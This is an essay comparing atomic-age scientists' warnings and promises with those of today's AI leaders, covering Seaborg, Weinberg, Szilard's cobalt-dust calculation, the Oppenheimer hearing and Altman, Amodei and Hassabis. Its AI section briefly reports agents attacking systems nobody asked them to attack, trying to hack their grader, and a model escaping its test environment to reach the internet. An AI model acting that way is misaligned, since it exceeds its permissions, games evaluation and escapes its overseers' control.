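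Seaborg agreed in a radio interview around 1967 (*NER Washington forum; Atomic Energy Commission Chairman Glenn T. Seaborg*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that without inspection countries could divert plutonium from power reactors to weapons. Inside the government, he and the AEC argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should make inspections compulsory, which European allies and parts of the State Department resisted. In 1967 Brazilian officials told him that they wanted to develop peaceful nuclear explosions. He concluded that they mainly wanted to keep the option of building weapons, though he was promoting the same technology at home.

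Seaborg also refused a request from President Nixon's aides to make speeches supporting a missile-defence system. In 1969 he backed a proposal to freeze the number and type of American and Soviet strategic weapons. Nixon's staff then excluded him from the discussions, and Nixon told him that he wanted his scientific but not his political advice.

These examples come mostly from Seaborg's own account, which shows him in a good light. When he resigned, TIME noted that the AEC had modernised the country's nuclear weapons under his leadership. But his support for arms control is well documented, and he did not stop warning when he took office. Holding office probably did affect which message the public heard more often, because he published his hopes in booklets and speeches but expressed many of his worries about weapons in closed meetings.

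Seaborg's work as a chemist may have mattered as much as his post. In *The Plutonium Economy of the Future*, Seaborg (1970) praised the versatility of plutonium, which he had helped discover at Berkeley thirty years earlier.

Lilienthal is a better example of the influence of office, because he praised atomic energy on the day of his appointment and criticised the whole effort after he left. But by 1963 he had also learned that none of the power reactors engineers had built had produced the cheap electricity people had expected.

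### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, was at least as hopeful about breeders as Seaborg. In his autobiography, excerpted in Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography* (2022), he says he became "obsessed" with the idea that humanity's whole future depended on breeders, because every country would need cheap, inexhaustible energy to reach the living standards of rich countries.

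Yet in 1971 he began comparing nuclear energy to the bargain of Faust, the scholar in German legend who gives his soul to the devil in return for knowledge and power. In a 1972 speech quoted by Nuclear Green (2010), he said, "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society." He said they offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, cheaper than fossil fuels and almost free of pollution when properly handled. In return, they demanded "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to.

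The danger Weinberg described came from peaceful reactors, so even a perfect agreement to abolish atomic weapons would not have removed it. Someone would still have to run the reactors carefully and guard their waste for as long as it remained dangerous.

In *Reflections on Chernobyl*, Weinberg (1986) explained that in 1971 he had not known how much vigilance the bargain would require or how serious the consequences of a lapse would be. He had expected accidents to become more frequent as the number of reactors grew. At an illustrative rate of one serious accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, the 25 power reactors that the United States had at the end of 1971 would have one about every 400 years. The thousand reactors that the AEC later expected by 2000 would have one about every ten years.

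Weinberg treated nuclear weapons in much the same way. In an essay quoted in Nuclear Green's *The Bell and The Bomb* (2008), he called hydrogen bombs an unprecedented threat to humanity and wrote that the "tradition of non-use" had to last forever. Both his hopes for atomic energy and his fears about it depended on whether institutions could stay careful indefinitely.

Weinberg spoke about the dangers of nuclear power while he was still running a laboratory that depended on AEC money, which suggests that people in office did not always play them down. But he may have lost the directorship in 1973 because of it. He later recalled that Congressman Chet Holifield, a powerful supporter of the AEC, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. The officials who remained may have sounded more hopeful partly because people who dwelt on the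 dangers were less likely to keep their posts.

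## How contemporaries judged the warnings and the promises

On 26 February 1950 four scientists told American radio listeners that hydrogen bombs could be built to kill everyone on earth. Within weeks David Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as AEC chairman, attacked a "new Cult of Doom". Other critics thought that scientists should stay out of politics, or that it was naive to expect any good from atomic energy while the same governments controlled it. In 1954 the US government revoked the security clearance of Oppenheimer, the best known of the advisers who had warned of nuclear catastrophe.

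### Szilard's 500 tons of heavy hydrogen

*The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) aired less than four weeks after Truman announced that work on the weapon would continue. Harrison Brown, a chemist who had worked on plutonium at Oak Ridge, led the discussion. The other speakers were Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard and the physicist Frederick Seitz.

Bethe said that a bomb a thousand times as powerful as existing ones would cause almost complete destruction ten miles away, so a single bomb could destroy greater New York. This was about right. Neutrons from the explosion would also turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which remains radioactive for thousands of years, and he thought enough bombs might make life impossible. Szilard rightly objected that this would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs. By the mid-1960s, weapons tests had roughly doubled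 the carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere, but this added only about half a per cent to the radiation people receive from natural sources.

Szilard worried about a bomb deliberately designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity. Most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so a designer could surround the bomb with an element chosen to stay radioactive for about five years. The explosion would throw the element into the air as dust, which would settle over the whole earth. Szilard calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, produced from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everybody.

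The calculation holds up fairly well. Fusion in heavy hydrogen releases between an eighth and a fifth of the fuel's mass as neutrons, so Szilard was cautious in assuming a tenth. If each neutron made one atom of cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about five years, fifty tons of neutrons would make 3,000 tons of cobalt-60, or about six grams per square kilometre of the earth's surface. Someone who stayed outdoors would receive very roughly 10 to 20 sieverts of radiation in a year. A dose of four or five sieverts received all at once kills about half the people exposed.

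Szilard's conclusion that everyone would die was less secure, because it assumed the dust would settle evenly and nobody would find shelter. Most of the dust would probably come down in the hemisphere where the bombs went off, and more of it where it rained. Szilard also said the scheme would not need a very large number of bombs, but 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would fill nearly two thousand bombs of the size Bethe had described. Completely burned, that much heavy hydrogen would release more energy than the whole American arsenal of 1960 could.

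When Brown asked whether any nation would kill everyone to avoid defeat, Szilard said he did not know. But he thought either side might threaten to, and that no enemy would dare ignore the threat, so a country about to lose a war could make itself "invincible". As far as anyone knows, no government has built a weapon that could kill everyone.

### Lilienthal's attack on the "Cult of Doom"

Lilienthal replied in a speech at New York's Town Hall, which TIME quoted at length. He said he knew in detail how destructive both kinds of bomb were, and asked what good could come from "extravagant and sensational" pictures of atomic war. He argued that such pictures would not deter the Soviet leaders, since men who frighten easily do not become "iron rulers". Their main effect, he said, was to make Americans feel confused and helpless, which helped the communists. He wanted people to understand the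 dangers and face them patiently instead of listening to the "Oracles of Annihilation".

As chairman of the AEC, Lilienthal had opposed an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In the passages TIME printed, he did not say Szilard's figures were wrong. His point about Soviet leaders missed the purpose of the broadcast, which was to inform Americans about a decision their government had just made. Before the decision, Bethe had opposed public discussion because it would tell the Russians that the United States thought the bomb feasible. Now he wanted people to discuss it quickly, before the armed forces built their plans around the hydrogen bomb as they had around the atomic bomb.

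Lilienthal's complaint about helplessness was stronger, because the four scientists suggested little that their listeners could do. Bethe and eleven other physicists had asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but Szilard said the sentiment in their statement impressed him more than its logic. Szilard discussed moving people out of the coastal cities, at a cost of at least 15 billion dollars a year, but then agreed that dispersal would not help against radioactive dust. Seitz described a large group of scientists who wanted faster military development to improve America's bargaining position. Szilard answered that many scientists could not see "what we are bargaining for". In 1946 the scientists had offered a plan for international control along with their warnings, but by 1950 they had no comparable plan.

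### What the surveys found

Lilienthal claimed that warnings made people feel helpless, which should have left the public frightened, but only a quarter of Americans admitted to being worried about the bomb in a 1946 survey. Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that 98 per cent had heard of the bomb and half said they were not at all worried about it. The Social Science Research Council had planned long interviews for the survey with adults across the United States in June and August, before and after the bomb tests at Bikini.

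Of the people who weren't worried about the bomb, only one in seven said it posed no threat, for example because only the United States had it. Most gave reasons that would apply to any distant problem, such as being too busy. Many felt they had no control over the bomb and treated this as a reason to stay calm. One man, who earned a dollar for every bushel of apples he picked, asked why he should worry about the bomb. Another person knew it could destroy cities but left the worrying to the government.

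The interviews also show which parts of the scientists' message people had accepted. Most of those who gave an answer agreed that other countries would have the bomb before long, and only 2 per cent of the public thought they never would. But only a quarter believed there was no defence against it, and well over a third expected American scientists to find one before any other country had the bomb. A third could not say what the United Nations was for, and those who could overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb.

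Gallup and other pollsters asked national samples of adults shorter questions. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) collected more than 500 surveys on nuclear weapons and foreign policy. Gallup asked one of the questions, about the "secret" of the bomb, four times in the first fourteen months.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the development of the bomb a good thing? | August 1945: 69 per cent yes | A few years later: 55 per cent yes | Gallup; Time |
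| Should the United States go on making atomic bombs? | May 1946: 61 per cent yes | In the same later poll: 70 per cent yes | Time |
| Should the UN Security Council control the secret, or should the United States (in some versions, with England) keep it? | August 1945: 73 per cent keep it, 19 per cent UN | October 1946: 75 per cent keep it, 18 per cent UN | Graham |

The share who wanted to keep the secret had dropped to 64 per cent between those two dates, but after a year of speeches and articles by scientists it was almost exactly where it had started. The wording probably made international control look less popular than it was. Eberhart found that most people thought UN control meant giving the secret away to foreign countries.

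Over the same years, people became less pleased that the bomb existed and more eager to build more bombs. Franck's committee had feared this effect in 1945, when it predicted that frightened nations would arm. But the warnings may not have caused the change. Graham found no evidence that opinions spread from experts and politicians to the general public, and argues that people reacted to events as the news reported them. The news was then full of quarrels with the Soviet Union. In March 1946, about seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they expected the country to be in another war within 25 years. Many of them must have been among those who said, a few months later, that the bomb did not worry them.

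The polls are less informative about the promised benefits. In September 1945 George Gallup attributed the 69 per cent approval of the bomb's development to people's belief that it had shortened the war and "pointed the way" to useful atomic energy, but his question did not mention power or medicine. In the same poll, taken within weeks of Japan's surrender, 85 per cent approved of the bomb's use, so relief at the war's end probably explains more of the result than hopes for cheap electricity do.

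### Scientists outside their field

Critics often asked the atomic scientists to limit their official statements to established scientific facts. According to Drueding, the scientists could not or would not do this. They replied that the bomb had permanently changed the relationship between science and society, and that people who understood it and had helped build it had a duty to say what it meant for politics.

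The critics had a point, because the Emergency Committee had presented a forecast about the end of civilisation as fact, and a physicist has no special knowledge of whether the Soviet Union would accept inspectors. But some of the most important questions were partly technical. Nobody could estimate how long the American monopoly would last without knowing how hard it was to make plutonium, and the scientists in Chicago answered that question much better than General Groves did.

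In his 1947 essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman denied that society had any right to make scientists responsible for how other people used their discoveries. He feared that a general duty to manage the consequences would destroy scientists' freedom to do research.

The scientists' movement eventually gave way to its critics. Drueding found internal memos that told members to separate political opinions carefully from scientific facts. She connects the memos with the fear of communism, which made political activity risky for anyone who needed a security clearance. The physicist Edward Condon, a prominent supporter of the movement, spent years under suspicion from the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which never proved anything against him. By 1950 a shortage of money and political trouble had more or less closed the movement down, so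 the oracles Lilienthal was attacking were already much weaker than in 1946.

Oppenheimer later accepted a version of the criticism. In 1965 he explained that when he said physicists had known sin, he meant the sin of pride, of "thinking we knew what was good for man". He called this "not the natural business of a scientist". He was talking about building the bomb and so changing history, but critics had said much the same about the scientists' politics.

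### Macdonald, Mumford and Blackett

Dwight Macdonald, who edited the small radical magazine *politics*, thought scientists had stayed too much within their field. In *The Bomb*, an essay written in the weeks after Hiroshima, he praised the few who had refused to work on the weapon for reacting "as whole men" rather than as specialists.

Macdonald also attacked the idea that atomic energy could be a force for good or evil, depending on how people used it. He called this an official platitude and named Conant among those who repeated it. He thought people had no such choice, because the governments that would control atomic energy had just used it on cities. He believed it would make rulers stronger without changing what they wanted, and that ordinary people should take an interest in it as its likely victims. He thought the real remedy was to break the power of the modern state, but he had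 no practical plan for doing so.

The critic Lewis Mumford, who wrote about cities and technology, complained that the authorities did not take the danger seriously enough. In *Gentlemen: You Are Mad!*, published in the *Saturday Review of Literature* on 2 March 1946, he wrote that madmen were governing the United States "in the name of order and security", and that some of them held the title of scientist. He was alarmed that officials kept making bombs so calmly, as if this were ordinary work. He wanted the country to stop at once and dismantle the bombs it had. Two weeks later Lilienthal's board finished a plan that would have let the United States keep making bombs while nations set up a system of control.

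Mumford's proposal was simple, and the United States had so few bombs in early 1946 that it would have given up little by accepting. But the proposal would not have stopped Stalin's programme, which was already under way. Macdonald's criticism of the promise of atomic plenty has held up better. The first large reactors in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all made plutonium for weapons, and governments developed atomic power largely for their own strategic reasons.

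Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had advised the Royal Navy during the war, thought the warnings exaggerated what atomic bombs could do. In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948), he pointed out that Germany had kept fighting through years of heavy bombing. He concluded that the few hundred atomic bombs a country might soon have could not quickly defeat a nation as large as the Soviet Union. His argument was reasonable for the weapons of 1948, but the hydrogen bomb made it obsolete within a few years.

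### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after a case that mixed his advice on weapons with his past connections to communists. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case, describes how his advice made him enemies. He humiliated Lewis Strauss before Congress in 1949 over the export of radioisotopes. He angered the Air Force by recommending small battlefield weapons and better air defences, and he urged Eisenhower to tell the public more about the arms race. When Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, Strauss told Eisenhower he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme.

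In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI found many of Borden's claims distorted but still thought Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official said the letter contained nothing new. On 23 December the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer charges that covered his associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

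In *Oppenheimer Replies*, Oppenheimer (1954) conceded many of the facts about his associations. He had given money to the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War through communist channels, and his wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party, but he said he had never joined. In early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier had told him that someone was offering to pass technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer rejected the idea but waited months to report it, and he admitted that he should have reported it at once.

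Oppenheimer replied in his letter that the AEC had asked his committee for advice on the hydrogen bomb and the committee had given it. He said he had dropped his opposition once Truman decided, and had then helped to solve the technical problems. He also listed at length what the committee had done to enlarge the American arsenal. Little in the letter suggests that he had once called the size of the atomic peril "our one great hope".

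A three-man board heard the case in April and May. It found that Oppenheimer was loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it considered his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "sufficiently disturbing". The AEC upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out. Henry Smyth, who had written the government's 1945 report on the bomb project, dissented.

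The Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion (1954) said that it attached no importance to Oppenheimer's views in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, since he was "entitled to his opinion". It relied on his associations and on "fundamental defects" in his character, and gave six examples of dishonesty. The most serious was that in 1943 he had told an army security officer a false story about the Chevalier incident, which he later called a "tissue of lies". But another example concerned the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had testified that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous" in 1949, and that he had not known what Glenn Seaborg, who was absent, thought. His files contained a letter Seaborg had written before the meeting, declining to oppose the bomb.

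The charges about Chevalier would have troubled any security officer, especially since Oppenheimer had visited him in Paris as recently as December 1953. But the government had known about most of these associations for years and had let Oppenheimer keep working. His colleague Isidor Rabi had signed the statement that called the hydrogen bomb an evil thing, yet Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and kept his clearance. Unwelcome advice alone was therefore not enough to ruin an adviser. Powerful people wanted to remove Oppenheimer because of his advice, and they were able to do so because of his past.

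Some journalists saw the danger at the time. Joseph and Stewart Alsop wrote in April 1954 that the physicists who doubted the hydrogen bomb "had a right to be wrong". The conservative *Chicago Tribune* suspected the administration of raising old matters to deprive Senator Joseph McCarthy of a talking point.

On 16 December 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's decision. She found that the agency had made the proceeding unfair by breaking its own rules. Her order did not decide whether the charges were true.

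### Did anyone accuse them of contradicting themselves?

Critics usually attacked either the warning or the promise. Lilienthal objected in 1950 to talk of doom, and the electricity companies objected in 1954 to Strauss's promise of cheap power, but neither complained that scientists had joined the two messages. Macdonald came closest, since he rejected the whole picture of a good atom and a bad one. He thought scientists and officials were naive to believe that the world could choose between them under its existing governments, but he did not say that the warning and the promise were inconsistent.

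Eberhart found a contradiction in the public's views. Most people who opposed giving the secret to the United Nations had said moments earlier that other countries would soon work it out themselves.

Roger Robb, the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer at his hearing, accused him of inconsistency over weapons, not over atomic plenty. Robb asked why a man who had helped choose targets for the first atomic bombs should have moral objections to a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer answered that his objections grew strong when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had.

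## What AI leaders' statements share with the atomic case

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In May 2023 they all signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They have all promised enormous benefits too, and unlike most atomic scientists of the 1940s, they often make these promises and give grave warnings at the same time.

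Sam Altman predicted benefits from AI and warned of its dangers in the same interview. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He also said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if a company let AI fully improve itself. He wanted governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI could become.

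In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create a world of abundance. A few paragraphs later, he worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His main evidence was a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, so his forecast depends on how quickly he expects such agents to become more capable.

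Hassabis warned in July that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* (2026). TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the "precious window before AGI arrives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. In June 2025, Hassabis made his boldest dated promise, telling the magazine *Wired* that if everything went well, AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030". Wilkins reported the promise in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025), but the headline omitted the condition.

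In the 1940s Robert Hutchins combined warnings of catastrophe with promises of plenty as strongly as AI leaders do now, but Oppenheimer and DuBridge knew how hard the engineering would be and promised little. AI leaders also know their engineering, but they promise more, partly because they derive both the warnings and the promises from one assumption about how capable AI will be. Amodei (2026) used the same definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January essay on the risks, as in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Anything that capable might find cures or overthrow governments. Soddy's hopes and fears also both came from one source, his estimate of the energy in an atom.

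Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, finds the combination suspicious. In Pillay's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, published in Time in 2025, she says it is odd to think that AI will be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody has thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape the controls people design. This is a good objection to anyone who takes control for granted, but Amodei describes AI systems as unpredictable and difficult to control, and still thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good.

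### Intelligence "too cheap to meter"

Altman has also borrowed the best-known phrase of the atomic age. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay that does not mention Lewis Strauss, he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." He had used the phrase in July 2024 to announce a new model, although customers paid a metered price of 15 cents for every million tokens, or fragments of words, that they fed into it.

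Altman's argument is better than Strauss's in one respect, because it addresses construction costs. Reactors ran on cheap fuel but were expensive to build, and Strauss had no answer to that. Altman expects robots to build data centres and more robots, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity it uses. He said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries.

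But robots do not yet build data centres, and an agent that works for hours uses far more electricity than a single query. People will also use more intelligence as it gets cheaper, as they would have done with electricity. Strauss probably used "too cheap to meter" to mean a fixed charge. In that sense, light users of ChatGPT already have it, because they pay a monthly fee or nothing, within limits. Companies that build products on the models usually pay by the token.

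### Good outcomes if people manage the risks

Franck's committee expected the benefits of atomic energy to follow an agreement on control. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposed a similar order. He wanted the industry to first solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. He then wanted it to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) cheap and widely available. The match is loose because Franck's condition was a treaty with inspectors, while Altman's was mainly a technical result, and he did not say who would decide that the industry had achieved it.

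By 30 November 2026, Sam Altman was also asking for an agreement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and his colleague Greg Brockman write that AI should give people more power and leave them in control. They call this belief "both the reason to keep building AI" and the reason to limit it. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that he would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

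DuBridge would have given up every peaceful use of atomic energy to prevent atomic war, whereas Altman would give up only superintelligence and calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI in the meantime.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants laws that limit the speed of development, but he opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Franck's committee had similarly wanted the United States to get ahead of its rivals if an agreement looked unlikely.

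We can judge how seriously people take such a condition partly by what they would give up for it. Franck's committee was prepared to do without large atomic power stations. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had previously called for 60 days. OpenAI paused training in September after a model escaped from its test environment and reached the internet. These delays are small compared with giving up an industry, but atomic power did not yet exist in 1945, so Franck and his colleagues had no customers to consider.

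### Benefits in exchange for control

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal plan used peaceful benefits to make international control attractive, but most AI proposals modelled on atomic control leave this part out. Vice's *The People Building AI with ‘Existential Risk’ Are Really Not Getting ‘Oppenheimer’* mentions that Altman wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to regulate AI. The body OpenAI proposed in May 2023 would inspect and audit the most powerful systems and could restrict their use. It would have the IAEA's later role as an inspector but not its original job of spreading the technology.

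In February 2025 Hassabis proposed an international research centre for AGI, like the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva, and a separate body to watch for unsafe projects, as the IAEA does. Lilienthal's board had put both jobs in one organisation so that inspectors would not fall behind the people they were watching. To address the same problem, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each AI company with the access of an employee, and he has committed Anthropic to accepting them.

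Hassabis's later proposal is more modest. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led body that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down. Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, which Wall Street firms pay to police them. Such a body might work well, but it would give other countries little reason to accept limits of their own.

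The closest match is "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked on policy at OpenAI. He named it after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use their control of advanced chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. This is a real exchange, since countries would gain by joining and lose by staying out. Such exchanges can help countries build weapons, as happened when India's bomb grew out of shared reactor technology.

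Britain's proposed Manchester Compact matches the atomic case less closely. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The outline lists beneficial use as one of several aims, not as a reward for accepting oversight.

Amodei's plan offers China even less. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on AI chip exports. He also argues that companies in democratic countries could slow down together without losing the American lead. Baruch's 1946 plan had a similar weakness, because it too preserved the American lead. China may still cooperate out of fear of an accident. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

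### From warning to promise and back

In 1953 Eisenhower's officials moved from a campaign about the danger of atomic weapons to a speech about sharing the benefits of atomic energy. Governments' attention to AI shifted in the same direction between 2023 and 2025. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI summit, which it named the AI Safety Summit. In February 2025 France hosted an AI Action Summit, where Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", as Pillay reports. In January 2026 Amodei complained that opportunity, not risk, was now driving many political decisions.

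Altman's emphasis changed too. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but his 2025 essay dwelt on the benefits. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described the essay's thesis as AI being all upside. That is a little unfair, because Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and admitted that nobody had solved alignment. Mowshowitz argued more carefully, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman was trying to reassure people about something that would go badly by default.

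Since then the AI leaders have moved back towards warning, so the comparison with the 1950s is only partial. Altman now asks for limits. Amodei published his long essay on benefits in 2024 and the one on dangers in 2026, whereas Teller and Seaborg warned in 1945 and made their most extravagant promises much later. Amodei says he changed his mind about speed because AI was beginning to build its own successors and because of the incident with OpenAI's agents.

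The AI leaders share Eisenhower's wish to offer people hope. Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to give people "something inspiring to fight for". *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), which the philosopher Stephen Cave wrote for the DeepMind Institute, part of Hassabis's company, makes a similar case. According to its summary, "averting apocalypse is not enough" and people also need visions of utopia. But wanting a hopeful ending does not make one more likely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that all will be well if everyone does their job.

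Project Plowshare sought peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. Amodei likewise expects a dangerous technology to be useful, with AI systems among the best tools for defending against other AI systems that someone has built carelessly or is misusing. His idea is more plausible, because an AI system that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it, whereas nobody found a peaceful use for nuclear explosives that American industry wanted.

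### Who compares AI leaders with Oppenheimer

Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (*Forbes*, August 2026) that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns "almost from the outset" but felt powerless to limit what they had made. He sees AI scientists raising the same kind of alarm today. Posner (2026) overstates the atomic scientists' early concern, since the discovery of fission led to little moral reflection among physicists. He also understates their influence, because their campaign against army control of atomic research ended with a civilian commission.

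Pillay's article quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI. Tegmark thinks many AI leaders now face an "Oppenheimer moment", like the scene in the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* in which scientists watch the army take their bombs away. He fears they will lose control of AI itself, and he wants to require companies to show how they will keep their models under control.

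Two writers used the comparison in 2023 to argue for cooperation between rival countries. In *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*, Gardels worried that Altman, who had called for working with China, might suffer as Oppenheimer did when the government revoked his security clearance. In *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, published in Scientific American, Senator Edward Markey argued that the United States had ignored Oppenheimer and started an arms race, and should now regulate AI. Markey did not mention that Oppenheimer had contributed to that race as chairman of the committee that put bombs ahead of reactors.

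Investors have used the comparison for a very different purpose. Erik Torenberg, who co-hosted Altman's December podcast, works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He wrote *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) in March, when Anthropic was refusing to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. He imagines Oppenheimer running a private company in 1945 and letting President Truman have the bomb only on certain conditions. The company offers a demonstration in an uninhabited place and a switch that disarms the bomb near cities. Torenberg concludes that if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, the government should control it.

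Torenberg is right that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But he attributes to Oppenheimer the opposite of his actual view. Franck's committee wanted a demonstration, while Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers told the government in June 1945 that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Torenberg's firm could also gain if the government moved its business from Anthropic to a company the firm has invested in.

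Critics have accused AI leaders of flattering themselves with the comparison. Vice argued in 2023 that these leaders would benefit greatly if investors, politicians and generals thought of AI as similar to nuclear weapons. It cited Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells AI to armed forces. Karp had compared AI with nuclear weapons while arguing that companies had an obligation to build it. Vice's description of ChatGPT as a "word calculator" is badly out of date, but its point about motives does not depend on how capable the models are. However, warnings also invite regulation, which companies usually try to avoid.

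In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to change all of politics, as nuclear weapons changed relations between countries and the industrial revolution changed economies. He therefore uses atomic history as a precedent for the danger and the industrial revolution for the wealth. Most of the other writers do much the same, and say little or nothing about the promise of atomic plenty.

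### Dates that someone can check

Oppenheimer gave dates for the stages of atomic power, and the Franck Report gave dates for the danger, so people could later check both forecasts against what happened. AI leaders have been less consistent about dating their forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: AI that can work out new insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Already correct |
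| Altman: robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Depends on which tasks count |
| Altman: abundant intelligence and energy | June 2025 | 2030s | He gave no measure |
| Hassabis: people begin to colonise the galaxy | June 2025 | 2030 | Depends on what counts as beginning |
| Amodei: "powerful AI" | January 2026 | As early as 2027 or 2028 | Against his detailed definition |
| Amodei: a swarm able to take over the internet | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | By careful tests, or if it happens |
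| Amodei: cures for most major diseases | September 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | Against a list of diseases |

Altman was right that AI would produce new insights, since it proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. But he put no date on his warning about self-improving AI, and in December he said it was hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly models smarter than people would achieve things. Hassabis didn't date his July warning either. Of the three, only Amodei dated both his warning and his promise, and he did so in one essay.

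Even Amodei's forecasts are less definite than Oppenheimer's. Oppenheimer called his dates a guess, but he said that special uses of atomic energy would "certainly" come in less than twenty years, so his forecast could be proved wrong. Amodei mostly says what AI "could" do. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that nothing in it was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", although he also saw a very strong chance of powerful AI within a few years. His hedging is more honest than presenting a forecast as fact, as the Emergency Committee did, but it makes his warnings harder to test.

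Warnings are harder to check than promises because people may act to prevent the harm. If AI companies slow down and no swarm takes over the internet, Amodei can reasonably say that slowing down helped, and his critics can say that the danger was never there. The Franck Report mostly avoided this problem by predicting what other countries could build regardless of what the United States did. AI leaders could similarly predict how AI models will score on tests of dangerous abilities, which evaluators can run before anyone is harmed.

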